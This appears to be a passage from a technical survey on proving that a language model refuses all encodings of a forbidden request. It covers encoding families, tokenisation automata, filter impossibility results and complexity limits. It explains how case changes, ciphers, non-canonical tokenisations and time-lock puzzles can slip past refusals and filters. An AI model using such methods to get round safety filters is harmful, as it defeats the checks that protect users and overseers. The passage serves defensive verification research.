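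With 186 nodes, the example is still easy to handle. A free substitution alphabet, in which the writer replaces each letter with any letter of the alphabet and different letters with different ones, is not. The five letters that recur at the peak now have 26, 25, 24, 23 and 22 possible replacements, so the diagram needs at least

$$26 \cdot 25 \cdot 24 \cdot 23 \cdot 22 = 7{,}893{,}600$$

nodes at that depth alone. The real number is far higher. The letters "o" and "d" are still to come, and they cannot use the replacements for "v", "a", "l" and "h", so the diagram also has to distinguish which letters those four have taken. They can have taken any 4 of the 21 remaining letters, which multiplies the number of nodes by 5,985, to about 47 billion. The family has about 308 trillion members, so the diagram still saves a lot compared with a list, but it is too large to build on an ordinary computer.

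A different reading order does not solve this problem. In any order, there is a point where ten of the 11 different letters have appeared. The last one can be encoded as any letter not yet used, so the diagram needs a separate node for each of the 5,311,735 possible sets of ten used letters. *A Generic Global Constraint based on MDDs* describes the requirement that all values differ as one of the most prominent rules with unmanageably large diagrams. A tester also cannot simply leave this rule out of the diagram and check it separately, because the same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can decide whether a diagram contains even one string that satisfies the rule. Such a method could also be used to find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, a problem for which no fast method is known.

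The tester can choose particular alphabets instead of allowing all of them. A diagram for 100 chosen alphabets needs at most 100 parallel paths, or about 2,200 nodes. The resulting guarantee covers only those 100 alphabets.

### Chains of transformations

A writer can apply several transformations in turn, such as a shift cipher and then Base64. A program compiles the result by running the transducers together, with one state for each combination of their states. A diagram with $N$ nodes followed by transducers with $p$ and $q$ states gives at most about $N \times p \times q$ combinations. For the shift cipher followed by Base64, the bound is 574 × 21 = 12,054. Three rounds of Base64 have up to 21^3 = 9,261 states, not counting the request's own nodes. A short, fixed chain is therefore manageable, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the writer can choose from ten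 transformations at each step and take up to four steps, there are also 11,110 possible chains, and the family is the union of all their results.

The product bounds only the size of an automaton that may have several paths for the same string. The deterministic diagram can be much larger when the finished string does not show which step changed what. Suppose one step capitalises some letters under one rule and a second step capitalises others under a different rule, so that a letter ends up as a capital if either step changed it. The resulting family, which contains the union of each set in one family with each set in the other, is called their join. Nakamura and colleagues construct pairs of families that each have small diagrams but whose join has an exponentially large one, whatever the order of the positions.

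The order of the steps also affects whether the strings still encode the request. Base64 distinguishes uppercase from lowercase letters, so changing the case after the Base64 conversion usually corrupts the message. The diagram would stay small, but most of its strings would no longer decode to the request.

### Families without a usable description

Some transformations, such as compression, have a short program but no small diagram. Many compressors replace a repeated passage with a reference to its earlier occurrence, so their next output can depend on any of the text they have kept in memory. A transducer would need a separate state for each possible text in that memory, and the number of states grows exponentially with the memory's size.

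Encryption under one known key produces one string or a few, which are easy to store. If any key is allowed, the family contains the encryptions of the request under all possible keys. When the text is longer than the key, this family should have no small diagram if the cipher is secure, because a small diagram could be used to quickly distinguish these encryptions from random strings, which secure ciphers are designed to prevent. With a one-time pad, where the key is a random string as long as the text, every string of the right length is an encryption of the request under some key, so the diagram is tiny. A model that refused this whole family would refuse every input of that length, including every encryption of "explain the water cycle", which also has 23 characters.

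No exact rule covers every paraphrase and translation of a request. A tester can write a pattern with several options for each word and compile it, as Kuchnik and colleagues do with regular expressions that stand for billions of strings. A guarantee that the model refuses every string matching the pattern may be worth having, but someone can always phrase the request in a way the pattern leaves out.

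Codes agreed within a conversation are the extreme case. If the user and the model have agreed that "blue" stands for the request, no one can tell this from the word alone. Any string could be an encoding under some agreement, so "all encodings of the request" is either the set of all strings or undefined until someone specifies which agreements count. An encoding family, by contrast, is fixed before the check begins.

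### Theoretical limits on filtering by meaning

Several papers prove that no filter can reliably separate harmful texts from harmless ones by meaning. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Since language models read and write programs, no filter can correctly judge all of those programs by their behaviour. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, where inputs, outputs and memory are limited.

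They therefore give a second argument for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that the filter has no information about which transformation they chose. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden after transformation if the recipient can still read it. Suppose that the filter permits some text $a$ and forbids some text $b$. Some reversible transformation turns $b$ into $a$, so an output of $a$ might be a transformed $b$, and the filter would have to forbid $a$ as well. A consistent filter must therefore permit everything or forbid everything.

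The argument depends heavily on allowing arbitrary transformations. A rule made up to turn a particular forbidden text into a particular harmless one is useless to someone who does not already know the forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues say that an attacker would in practice need a general method such as encryption, and that current models may not carry out every transformation correctly. The argument also covers only outputs, not inputs.

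Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that a filter can fail even when all lengths are limited. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. In the standard puzzle, the solver has to square a number $t$ times in a row and keep only the remainder after division by $n$:

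$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n.$$

The puzzle's creator knows the prime factors of $n$ and can take a shortcut, while everyone else has to carry out the $t$ steps one after another, even with many computers. Ball and colleagues construct a model that has enough time to solve such a puzzle hidden in an innocent-looking prompt and then follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish these prompts from harmless ones. If the model and the user share a secret key, or the model has a public key, the result extends to any polynomial-time filter.

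These theorems show only that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may seem contrived. The theorems also assume that there are very many harmless prompts among which to hide the harmful ones, and that the filter cannot see the model's weights. Ball and colleagues conclude that access to the model's inputs and outputs alone is not enough for safety. A proof about an encoding family can use the weights, and may take much longer than the model takes to answer. The family is also fixed in advance, so a filter with its diagram can recognise every member in one pass, and a service could remove many such variants before the model reads them.

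The difference between a fixed set of strings and a meaning is central to Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They consider a model that can produce every finite string, and prove that a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all others if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, although these may be rare in ordinary use. A list of banned phrasings given by a finite automaton is decidable, and checking a text against it takes one step per character. Amer and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the argument about disguised outputs, because their forbidden set is fixed, while the set in that argument depends on what the recipient can decode.

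They also show that a perfect filter exists for any given length limit, because there are finitely many forbidden strings, but that no single method can construct the filter from the limit if the policy is undecidable in general. An encoding family avoids this difficulty because its rule and the refusal test are both fixed procedures that always give an answer. If the responses also have a maximum length and the decoding is deterministic, the claim that the model refuses every encoding in the family is decidable. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) similarly shows that exhaustive enumeration can settle questions about the behaviour of programs in general when their running time and number of states are limited.

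The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation. Checking the running example in mixed case by enumeration, with 100-token responses, takes about 105 million forward passes. With five forms for each letter, it takes about 9.5 × 10^15, although both diagrams have 24 nodes.

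## From characters to tokens

A language model takes tokens as input, but the edges of the diagrams described so far carry single characters. In the mixed-case diagram, "reveal" and "rEveaL" are both paths of six edges, but a tokeniser might turn the first into one or two tokens and the second into four or five. The tester therefore needs a diagram whose edges carry tokens.

### Byte-pair encoding

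Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, a program splits a large collection of text into single characters (in practice, bytes). It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The merges, in the order they were made, form a ranked list of merge rules.

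To tokenise a new string, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the highest-ranked rule that fits anywhere, at the leftmost place where it fits, repeating this until no rule fits. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) gives an example with the rules t+o, g+y, l+o, p+o and lo+gy, ranked in that order, which turn "topology" into "to", "po" and "logy". The result is the canonical tokenisation, and it is not always the split one would expect. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are also tokens.

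Because the merges do not run from left to right, a change in one place can alter tokens elsewhere. Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, shows that under GPT-2's merge rules, text added at the end of a string can change the tokens of at most the last 129 bytes before it, whereas a character added at the start can shift every later boundary, however long the string is. For example, if the only rule is a+a, "aaaa" becomes "aa", "aa". With another "a" in front, the result is "aa", "aa", "a", so the original four letters are now split after the first and third instead of after the second. GPT-2 has 244 merge rules that can cause such unlimited shifts.

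Nidhögg's analysis leaves out the pre-tokeniser, which first cuts the text into chunks, usually at spaces and punctuation. Merges cannot cross chunk boundaries, so in ordinary text a changed letter usually affects only the tokens of its own word. The rest of the running example has the same tokens after "reveal" as after "REVEAL", so a diagram can still store it once.

### All tokenisations of one string

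*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that compiles all tokenisations of a string, canonical or not, into an MDD. Each node is a position in the string, and an edge leads from one position to a later one if the characters between them form a token. The algorithm starts at position 0, draws an edge for every token that matches the beginning of the string, and repeats this for the text that remains after each token. It saves the diagram for each remainder and reuses it whenever another sequence of tokens reaches the same position.

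Take the string "cat" and the tokens "c", "a", "t", "ca", "at" and "cat". The nodes are the positions 0 to 3. From position 2, only "t" leads to the end. From position 1, "a" leads to position 2 and "at" to the end. From position 0, "c" leads to position 1, "ca" to position 2 and "cat" to the end. Counting paths backwards from the end, as in a character diagram, gives

$$C(3) = 1,\quad C(2) = 1,\quad C(1) = 1 + 1 = 2,\quad C(0) = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.$$

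The four tokenisations of "cat" are "c|a|t", "c|at", "ca|t" and "cat". Both "c|a" and "ca" lead to position 2, so the diagram stores the remaining "t" only once.

A string of $n$ characters needs at most $n+1$ nodes and $n(n+1)/2$ edges, which is 24 nodes and 276 edges for "reveal the secret codes". The diagram would reach that size only if every substring were a token. The string would then have 2^22 = 4,194,304 tokenisations, because each of the 22 gaps between characters could be a boundary or not. Real vocabularies allow fewer. With the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, Geh and colleagues count 52 tokenisations of the word "Tokens" and more than 10^267 of their paper's abstract. Six letters can be split in only 32 ways, so the 52 tokenisations presumably include the space marker that Llama 2's tokeniser puts in front of a word.

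The diagram makes it easy to count these sequences and draw one at random, but Geh and colleagues prove that finding the most probable one under a language model is NP-hard.

### From one string to a family

An encoding family contains many strings, and compiling each one separately would lose the advantage of the character diagram. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) offers a way to convert the whole diagram to tokens at once. Koo, Liu and He designed the method to force a model's output into a fixed format, but it also works for inputs. They build a detokenising transducer, which reads tokens and writes the characters they stand for. The transducer has one loop for each token, starting and ending at a central state.

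The tester then composes the character diagram with this transducer. The result has an edge labeled with a token from node $p$ to node $q$ exactly when the token's characters spell a path from $p$ to $q$ in the character diagram. Suppose the last letter of "cat" may be upper or lower case and the vocabulary also contains "T". The diagram keeps its four nodes and gains one edge, "T", from position 2 to the end. The numbers of paths from each node to the end, starting with the end node and working back, are now 1, 2, 3 and 6. Four of the six paths from the first node spell "cat", and two, "c|a|T" and "ca|T", spell "caT".

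Composition adds edges but no nodes, because a token's characters match at most one path from a given node. The token diagram for all 1,048,576 mixed-case forms of the running example therefore has at most 24 nodes. Cognetta and Okazaki prove that the result is deterministic, so the tester can skip determinization, which may take exponential time, and the whole conversion takes polynomial time.

A uniform draw from the token diagram is uniform over tokenisations, not strings, so in the example above it would produce "cat" twice as often as "caT". For a statistical claim about strings, the tester should draw from the character diagram and tokenise the result. Conversion also drops any string that cannot be spelled with tokens in the vocabulary, as Koo and colleagues point out. Vocabularies that have a token for every byte avoid this problem, but the diagram must then be written in bytes too,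 because a lookalike letter from another alphabet takes at least two bytes in the usual encoding and a token may end partway through it.

### Keeping only the canonical tokenisations

If only canonical tokenisations can reach the model, most paths in the token diagram are unnecessary. In *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA*, Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe (2024) build a diagram without these paths by applying the merge rules one at a time to the character diagram. Suppose the rules are a+t, c+a and c+at, in that order, and the family is again "cat" and "caT". Before any merges, "c" leads from node 0 to node 1, "a" from node 1 to node 2, and "t" or "T" from node 2 to node 3.

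1. The rule a+t adds an edge "at" from node 1 to node 3. The edge "a" now leads to a copy of node 2 whose only exit is "T", so "t" can no longer follow "a".
2. The rule c+a adds an edge "ca" from node 0 to that copy. The edge "c" now leads to a copy of node 1 whose only exit is "at".
3. The rule c+at adds an edge "cat" from node 0 to node 3. The edge "c" now leads to a copy without exits, which the program removes.

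The remaining paths are "cat" and "ca|T", one for each string.

Berglund and colleagues prove that if the character diagram has $n$ nodes, any one character leads to at most $k$ different nodes, and there are $m$ rules, the result has at most $n + km$ nodes. This is far fewer than if each rule doubled the number of nodes. In the mixed-case example, $n$ is 24 and $k$ is 6, because the sentence contains six e's. With GPT-2's roughly 50,000 rules, the limit is about 300,000 nodes. The actual number should be far lower, since a rule adds no nodes unless its two tokens occur next to each other somewhere in the family. Cognetta and Okazaki use a different construction with a three-state transducer for each rule, and also prove that the result has polynomial size.

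Vieira and colleagues found a simpler test. A token sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical. A pair is canonical if tokenising its text gives the same two tokens back. The tester can start from the diagram of all tokenisations, split each node according to the last token read, and delete every edge that completes a non-canonical pair. In the example, "c|a", "c|at", "a|t" and "ca|t" fail the test and "ca|T" passes, which leaves the same two paths as before. The split diagram has at most one more node than the original had edges.

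The pair test also covers more tokenisers. Berglund and colleagues assume that whenever a rule uses a token of several characters, an earlier rule has produced it. Vieira and colleagues report that the assumption holds for GPT-2 but not for Llama. Nidhögg proves the pair test correct for every list of merge rules. An automaton for all canonical sequences in GPT-2's vocabulary would have 50,000 states and nearly 2.5 billion edges, but a tester needs to check only the pairs in the family's diagram.

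The pre-tokeniser can make the pair test wrong. In GPT-2, two line breaks in a row form one token at the end of a text but two tokens if a word follows. The test rejects the two-token form even when a word follows. If the diagram wrongly leaves out a canonical sequence, a proof based on it misses an input that users can send. Keeping a non-canonical sequence by mistake is safer, because the proof then covers more than it needs to. Vieira and colleagues corrected the errors they found in a collection of text, but they may have missed some. As a full solution, they suggest modelling the pre-tokeniser with its own transducer.

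Counting a diagram's paths partly checks that it is correct. A correct diagram has exactly one path per string, so the diagram for the mixed-case family must have 1,048,576 paths. Any other count means there is an error, but a matching count does not rule one out, because missing and surplus paths could cancel out.

### Access to text and access to tokens

The tokenisations a proof must cover depend on what users can send. If a service accepts text and tokenises it itself, each string reaches the model as only one token sequence. The universal claim then needs one case per string, and $M(x)$ denotes the response to the canonical tokenisation of $x$.

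Someone who has the model's weights can feed it any token sequence, as can a user of an interface that accepts token numbers directly. If $T(x)$ is the set of all tokenisations of $x$, the claim for these users is

$$\forall x \in D,\ \forall t \in T(x):\quad R(M(t)) = 1.$$

The number of cases is now the number of paths in the full token diagram. This stronger claim is most useful for services that accept tokens but keep the weights private, because a person with the weights can also retrain the model, and a proof about the original model does not cover the retrained one.

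Non-canonical sequences can also occur in a service that accepts only text. Geh and colleagues found that the longer a model's output is, the more likely its tokens are to be non-canonical. If a chat service keeps the tokens of earlier replies instead of tokenising the conversation again, the next input may contain such sequences. Ghosh and Jyothi mention another case in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), where developers shrink or replace a model's vocabulary after training. The model then receives text split in ways it did not see in training, and a proof has to use the new tokeniser.

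### How models respond to other tokenisations

A guarantee for canonical tokenisations would extend to non-canonical ones if the model responded to them all in the same way, but earlier research has found that safety training does not reliably carry over to non-canonical tokenisations. Two studies from 2026 measure how much these tokenisations affect the accuracy of a model's answers, but neither measures refusals.

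Ghosh and Jyothi tested three models on six sets of questions in 27 languages. They replaced the canonical tokenisation of each prompt, including the instructions and answer options, with a path drawn uniformly at random from the MDD, and averaged the results over five draws. In a separate test, they split the text into single characters.

| Model | Average score, canonical | Relative drop, random tokenisation | Relative drop, single characters |
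|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Drawing tokenisations uniformly mostly produces heavily split text, because a string can be cut into short tokens in many more ways than into long ones. This makes the inputs longer, which might explain the lower scores. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one of the tests using only tokenisations within 5 per cent of the canonical length. Most of the gap remained, so the position of the boundaries matters too. English was more stable than most other languages, so tests in English alone would underestimate the effect.

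Steger and colleagues studied whether training can remove this sensitivity. They trained a small Llama model to answer questions about the letters in words. After training on canonically tokenised text, it answered 94 per cent correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points when they tokenised the questions at random. They then trained it on text with about one extra split for every two tokens. This reduced the drop to less than one point and left accuracy on canonical inputs about the same.

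The worst case improved much less than the average. When Steger and colleagues searched for the most damaging tokenisation of each question, the accuracy of the canonically trained model fell to 6.1 per cent. A model trained on evenly sampled tokenisations still fell to 69.6 per cent, although random tokenisations hardly affected it. The search was not exhaustive, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

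Ghosh and Jyothi saw a smaller benefit from training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, each in up to 30 tokenisations, and tested it in all 27 languages. Accuracy rose from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent on random tokenisations and from 78.3 to 81.8 per cent on canonical ones, so the relative drop from canonical to random hardly changed. Training on 30 identical canonical copies of each question raised accuracy on random tokenisations to 73.7 per cent, so the variety of tokenisations added only about one point. Steger and colleagues used about 10,000 training examples and tested the model on the same type of question as in training, which may explain why their improvement was much larger.

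## Running a model exactly over a compiled set

Counting the strings in a diagram takes one pass over its edges, because the count at a node depends only on what can follow that node. If a model could also be run once per node, 24 evaluations would be enough to check all 1,048,576 strings in the running example. A transformer can't be run this way, because its computation at a node depends on the path that led there.

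### Why merged nodes need separate computations

A diagram sends "reveal" and "REVEAL" to the same node because the same endings can follow both. To continue from that node only once, the model would also have to be in the same internal state after both prefixes. Let $E(u)$ again be the set of endings that can follow a prefix $u$, and let $s(u)$ be the model's state after reading $u$. The number of separate computations at depth $d$ is then

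$$S_d = \bigl|\{\, (E(u), s(u)) : u \text{ is the first } d \text{ tokens of a member of } D \,\}\bigr|.$$

If the state depended only on the depth, $S_d$ would equal the number of diagram nodes at that depth. If every prefix produces its own state, $S_d$ is the number of different prefixes, which is the width of the trie at that depth.

In a transformer, the state consists of the stored keys and values of all tokens so far, so the states after "reveal" and "REVEAL" differ from the first position onwards. The difference almost never disappears completely by the last position, whose final vector alone determines the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for a standard transformer with smooth components, random starting weights and any finite number of training steps. With probability one, any two different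 prompts give different final vectors at the last position.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove this by treating the squared distance between the vectors of two fixed prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because they construct one setting of the weights where the two vectors differ. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the set where it is zero with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

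The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two within a distance of 10^-6. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. A larger test added every possible next token to ten prompts. Neither test focused on prompts that differ only in the case of an early letter, and the vectors of those prompts may be much closer together. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from the model's internal vectors to its output probabilities, with the same caveat about rounding.

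Different vectors can lead to the same verdict. If the model refuses every member of the family, the set of refused strings is the family itself, with the same 24-node diagram. But the tester can only draw that diagram after establishing the verdicts, so exact evaluation has to follow the trie. Merging states that are only similar requires a sound bound on the resulting error.

### What a prefix cache saves

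A token step is the computation for one token, given the stored results for all tokens before it. For simplicity, we assume that each character is one token. Without a prefix cache, the running example takes 23 × 1,048,576 = 24,117,248 token steps. With a cache, it takes one step for each trie node other than the root, or 2,130,494 steps, about 11 times fewer.

The saving depends on where in the string the choices occur, which hardly matters to the diagram.

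| Letters that may be capitals | Strings | Diagram nodes | Steps without cache | Steps with cache | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only those in "codes" | 32 | 24 | 736 | 80 | 9.2 times |
| only those in "reveal" | 64 | 24 | 1,472 | 1,214 | 1.2 times |
| any, but at most two | 211 | 66 | 4,853 | 1,749 | 2.8 times |
| any | 1,048,576 | 24 | 24,117,248 | 2,130,494 | 11.3 times |

When only "codes" varies, the model processes the 18 characters before it once. But when only "reveal" varies, the model has to process " the secret codes" 64 times, although the diagram stores those words once.

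Caching shared prefixes reduces the number of token steps by at most a factor of the string length, however regular the family is. Each string ends at its own node in the trie, so the model needs at least one step per string. Even with a perfect cache, processing the prompts alone for all mixed-case forms of a 60-letter sentence would take about 73,000 years at a million token steps per second.

Fixed text before the request costs little. A system prompt of 1,000 tokens adds only 1,000 steps, because all strings share it. Fixed text after the request is expensive, and chat services always add some, at least a marker that ends the user's turn and opens the model's. The model has to recompute this text for every string, because its vectors depend on the request before it. With $k$ such tokens, the saving in the running example falls to about

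$$\frac{23 + k}{2.03 + k},$$

or 2.7 times for ten tokens. The response adds still more steps. Even if the model gives the same refusal word for word to every string, each copy follows a different prompt and needs its own computation. With responses of 100 tokens and no fixed text after the request, the total falls only from about 129 million steps to 107 million, or by 17 per cent.

Memory is a smaller problem. At 128 KiB per token, the whole trie for Llama-3.1-8B would take up about 260 GiB, but the tester never needs to store all of it at once. In depth-first order, the program finishes all strings that begin with one prefix before it moves on to the next. After "reveal the secret codes" it goes back one letter and tries "reveal the secret codeS", then goes back two letters, and so on. It can delete the stored vectors for a branch as soon as it leaves that branch. *SGLang* (2023) proves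 that this order gets the most reuse possible from a cache just large enough for the longest single input. *Prefix Sharing Is a Sorting Problem* (He, 2026) shows that the total work is then the same as with an unlimited cache, provided the cache discards the least recently used branch ends first. In the running example, 23 tokens take up less than 3 MiB, or about 15 MiB with a response of 100 tokens, so a tester could run 400 branches in parallel in about 6 GiB.

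### ReLM: searching a compiled set with a model

ReLM, a system Kuchnik and colleagues built to test language models, runs a model over a set of strings without first listing them. A query consists of a regular expression, a model, a rule for picking tokens and a traversal method. ReLM compiles the expression into an automaton over characters, then into one over tokens that includes either all tokenisations or only the canonical ones. It returns the strings that match the expression and that the model can produce under the token-picking rule.

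One method of traversal finds the most probable strings first. ReLM gives each token the cost

$$-\log P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}),$$

so that the cost of a string is the sum over its tokens and the cheapest string is the most probable. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, always extends the cheapest unfinished prefix. Because the costs depend on the whole prefix, two prefixes that reach the same state of the automaton still need separate model runs. The search therefore unfolds the automaton into a trie, but only builds the parts it visits.

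ReLM can also skip many strings at once. Many systems restrict the model to the $k$ most probable next tokens. If a token is not among them, the model cannot produce any string that continues with it, so ReLM drops them all. With GPT-2, this reduces the number of branches at each step from up to 50,257 to at most $k$, which was 40 in several of the tests.

This shortcut does not work for refusal, where the strings in the set come from the user. "rEveal the seCret codes" is a possible input even if the model would never write it. ReLM has the same problem when a query contains a set of possible prompts, and it exempts them from the top-$k$ rule. In an early version, prompts carried no penalty in the search, so it had to visit every prompt before returning its first result. Kuchnik and colleagues then put probable prompts first, which cut the wait to tens of seconds, but ReLM still doesn't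 discard any prompts.

The other method draws strings at random, weighted by path counts. When Kuchnik and colleagues left out these weights in a test with one-character edits, 80 per cent of the edits fell within the first six characters instead of being spread over about 20.

ReLM was tested on two versions of GPT-2, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters. When searching for web addresses that the model had memorised, ReLM found working ones 15 times as fast as ordinary sampling, mainly because it never tried the same address twice and started with the most probable ones. When the task was to predict the last word of a passage, restricting the answer to suitable words raised the larger model's accuracy from 41.6 to 71 per cent. The results of a gender bias test depended on whether the set included spelling edits and non-canonical tokenisations, so the choice of encoding family can change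 a conclusion about a model.

Adamson and Song (2025), in *Replicating ReLM Results*, repeated three of the experiments on a smaller scale. Their search for web addresses was about 10 times faster, which they attribute to using 1,000 samples instead of 10,000. Unlike the original study, they counted addresses that redirect to another page as working. On the last-word test, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 35 to 48 per cent over 100 passages, compared with 27 to 52 per cent over 500 in the original.

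All these experiments look for probable strings or estimate frequencies. ReLM's shortest-path search can also continue until it has visited every string in a finite set. Applying a refusal test to each string could then prove that the model refuses every member of a small family, but this would require running the model over the full trie.

### Hardness with a small diagram

Geh and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can use the model's weights to avoid the trie efficiently for every model. They consider the diagram of all tokenisations of one string and show that deciding whether any of them has a probability above a given threshold is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

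Their proof starts from one of those problems, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula contains variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of up to three conditions to hold. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. For a formula with $n$ variables and $K$ clauses, the construction works as follows:

1. The string consists of "abc" repeated $n$ times, followed by $K$ copies of "d". The vocabulary is "a", "bc", "ab", "c" and "d".
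2. Each "abc" can be split into "a|bc", which stands for true, or "ab|c", which stands for false. The string therefore has $2^n$ tokenisations, but its diagram has only $3n + K + 1$ nodes.
3. The model gives both ways of splitting "abc" the same probability, 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405.
4. At the $k$-th "d", the model checks clause $k$ against the earlier splits. It gives "d" a probability of 0.9 if they satisfy the clause and 0.025 if they don't.

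The formula "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_2$)" gives the string "abcabcdd", which has four tokenisations and a diagram of nine nodes. The two tokenisations in which $x_2$ is true satisfy both clauses and have probability 0.405² × 0.9² ≈ 0.133. Each of the other two fails one clause and has probability 0.405² × 0.9 × 0.025 ≈ 0.004. For a formula with $n$ variables and $K$ clauses, a tokenisation's probability exceeds half of $0.405^n \times 0.9^K$ exactly when the tokenisation satisfies the formula, so a fast method for finding the most probable tokenisation would solve 3-SAT.

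Adding up the probabilities of all tokenisations is at least as hard. Geh and colleagues change the last step so that tokenisations that fail a clause contribute almost nothing. Dividing the total by $0.405^n$ and rounding then gives the number of solutions of the formula. Computing the total is therefore #P-hard, where #P is the class of problems of counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists.

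An argument similar to that of Geh and colleagues applies to refusal, although they do not discuss it. In a sentence of $n$ letters in mixed case, a capital in the $i$-th position can mean that $x_i$ is true. A model could comply with the request if the capitals satisfy a given 3-SAT formula, and refuse otherwise. A clause might require that "r" is a capital, "v" is lowercase, or "l" is a capital. Each clause involves at most three letters, so the model can check the formula quickly. Some encoding escapes refusal exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether any member of $D$ escapes refusal is therefore NP-hard, even though the diagram has only one node per position. If decoding is deterministic and the response length is limited, running the model once can confirm a failure, so the problem is NP-complete. Counting the encodings that escape refusal is #P-hard.

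These results describe the worst case. Geh and colleagues assume that the class of models includes every possible next-token distribution, and the proof builds a new model for each formula. A developer's trained model is fixed, and nothing suggests that its refusals depend on a hard puzzle about capital letters. Its limited context also allows only finitely many inputs, so results about how the amount of computation grows with problem size do not strictly apply to it.

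Still, Geh and colleagues found the search for the most probable tokenisation difficult for real models too. They used branch and bound, starting with the probability of the canonical tokenisation and dropping any partial path whose probability fell below it. This never discards the most probable tokenisation, because each further token can only lower a path's probability. They tested three models on an 18-word sentence, adding the words gradually, with a one-hour limit. The search time grew exponentially with the number of characters, and longer strings soon became infeasible. The most probable tokenisation they found was always the canonical one.

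The canonical tokenisation of a string is usually, but not always, the most probable one. Under Google's model Gemma, the canonical tokenisation of "tongueless" with a space before it has three pieces and 47 per cent of the probability, while the split into "tongue" and "less" has 52 per cent. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical tokenisation has only 0.04 per cent, while a non-canonical one has over 99 per cent. A tester therefore cannot assume in a proof that the canonical tokenisation is the most probable.

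Branch and bound would also need a new rule for dropping branches when checking refusal. The probability of a partial string limits the probability of all its completions, but the model's response to "reveal the sec" doesn't obviously limit its responses to the completed requests. To drop a branch safely, the verifier needs a sound bound on the model's responses to every completion in that branch.

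### The limit on black-box queries

A verifier that can only submit inputs and read responses faces a stricter limit. In the worst case it needs on the order of $|D|$ queries, as Agarwal and colleagues state. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because a model that refuses every encoding gives the same answers as one that complies with only one encoding, until the verifier tests that encoding. Proving that a model refuses every encoding in the running example therefore takes all 1,048,576 queries.

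This limit does not depend on P ≠ NP, but it applies only to verifiers with no access to the model's internals and no prior information about it. The 3-SAT argument also covers verifiers that have the weights, but it assumes P ≠ NP and does not rule out that particular models are easy to verify.

### When exact merging works

Exact merging works when the model's next step depends on only a small part of the earlier text. Geh and colleagues mention bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before. For such a model, the tester splits each diagram node by the last token read, then finds the most probable path in one pass. In the running example, this gives two nodes after each letter, one lowercase and one capital, and one node after each space. The total, including the root, is 44 nodes instead of more than two million.

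If the model has $q$ possible states and the diagram has $N_d$ nodes at depth $d$, the combined diagram has at most $q \times N_d$ nodes at that depth. If only the last five characters mattered, the running example would need at most 2^5 = 32 nodes at each depth. Restricting each layer of a transformer to the last five tokens does not guarantee this bound, because each additional layer can bring in information from further back.

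The number of states also has to be small. A recurrent model summarises all earlier text in a fixed-size vector, which can take only finitely many values on a real computer. But because the vector contains thousands of numbers, it has far more possible values than most families have strings, and two prefixes may never produce the same vector.

Agarwal and colleagues use a more general criterion from automata theory. Suppose that a function $f$ assigns a number to every string, such as the probability of a particular response. Arrange its values in an infinite table with one row for each prefix $p$, one column for each ending $s$, and the entry

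$$H[p, s] = f(ps).$$

Two prefixes with identical rows are interchangeable. If every row is a weighted sum of the same $r$ rows, a weighted automaton with $r$ states can compute $f$ exactly. Such an automaton multiplies the numbers on the edges of each path and adds up the results. The tester can then add the vectors of all prefixes that meet at a diagram node to get the exact sum of $f$ over the family in one pass. This sum gives the average over the family but not the worst case, because it does not preserve the individual values. It is also unclear whether trained transformers come close to having a small $r$. Agarwal and colleagues propose a method for extracting the automaton, but the work it requires grows exponentially with string length, and they have not tried it on a real model.

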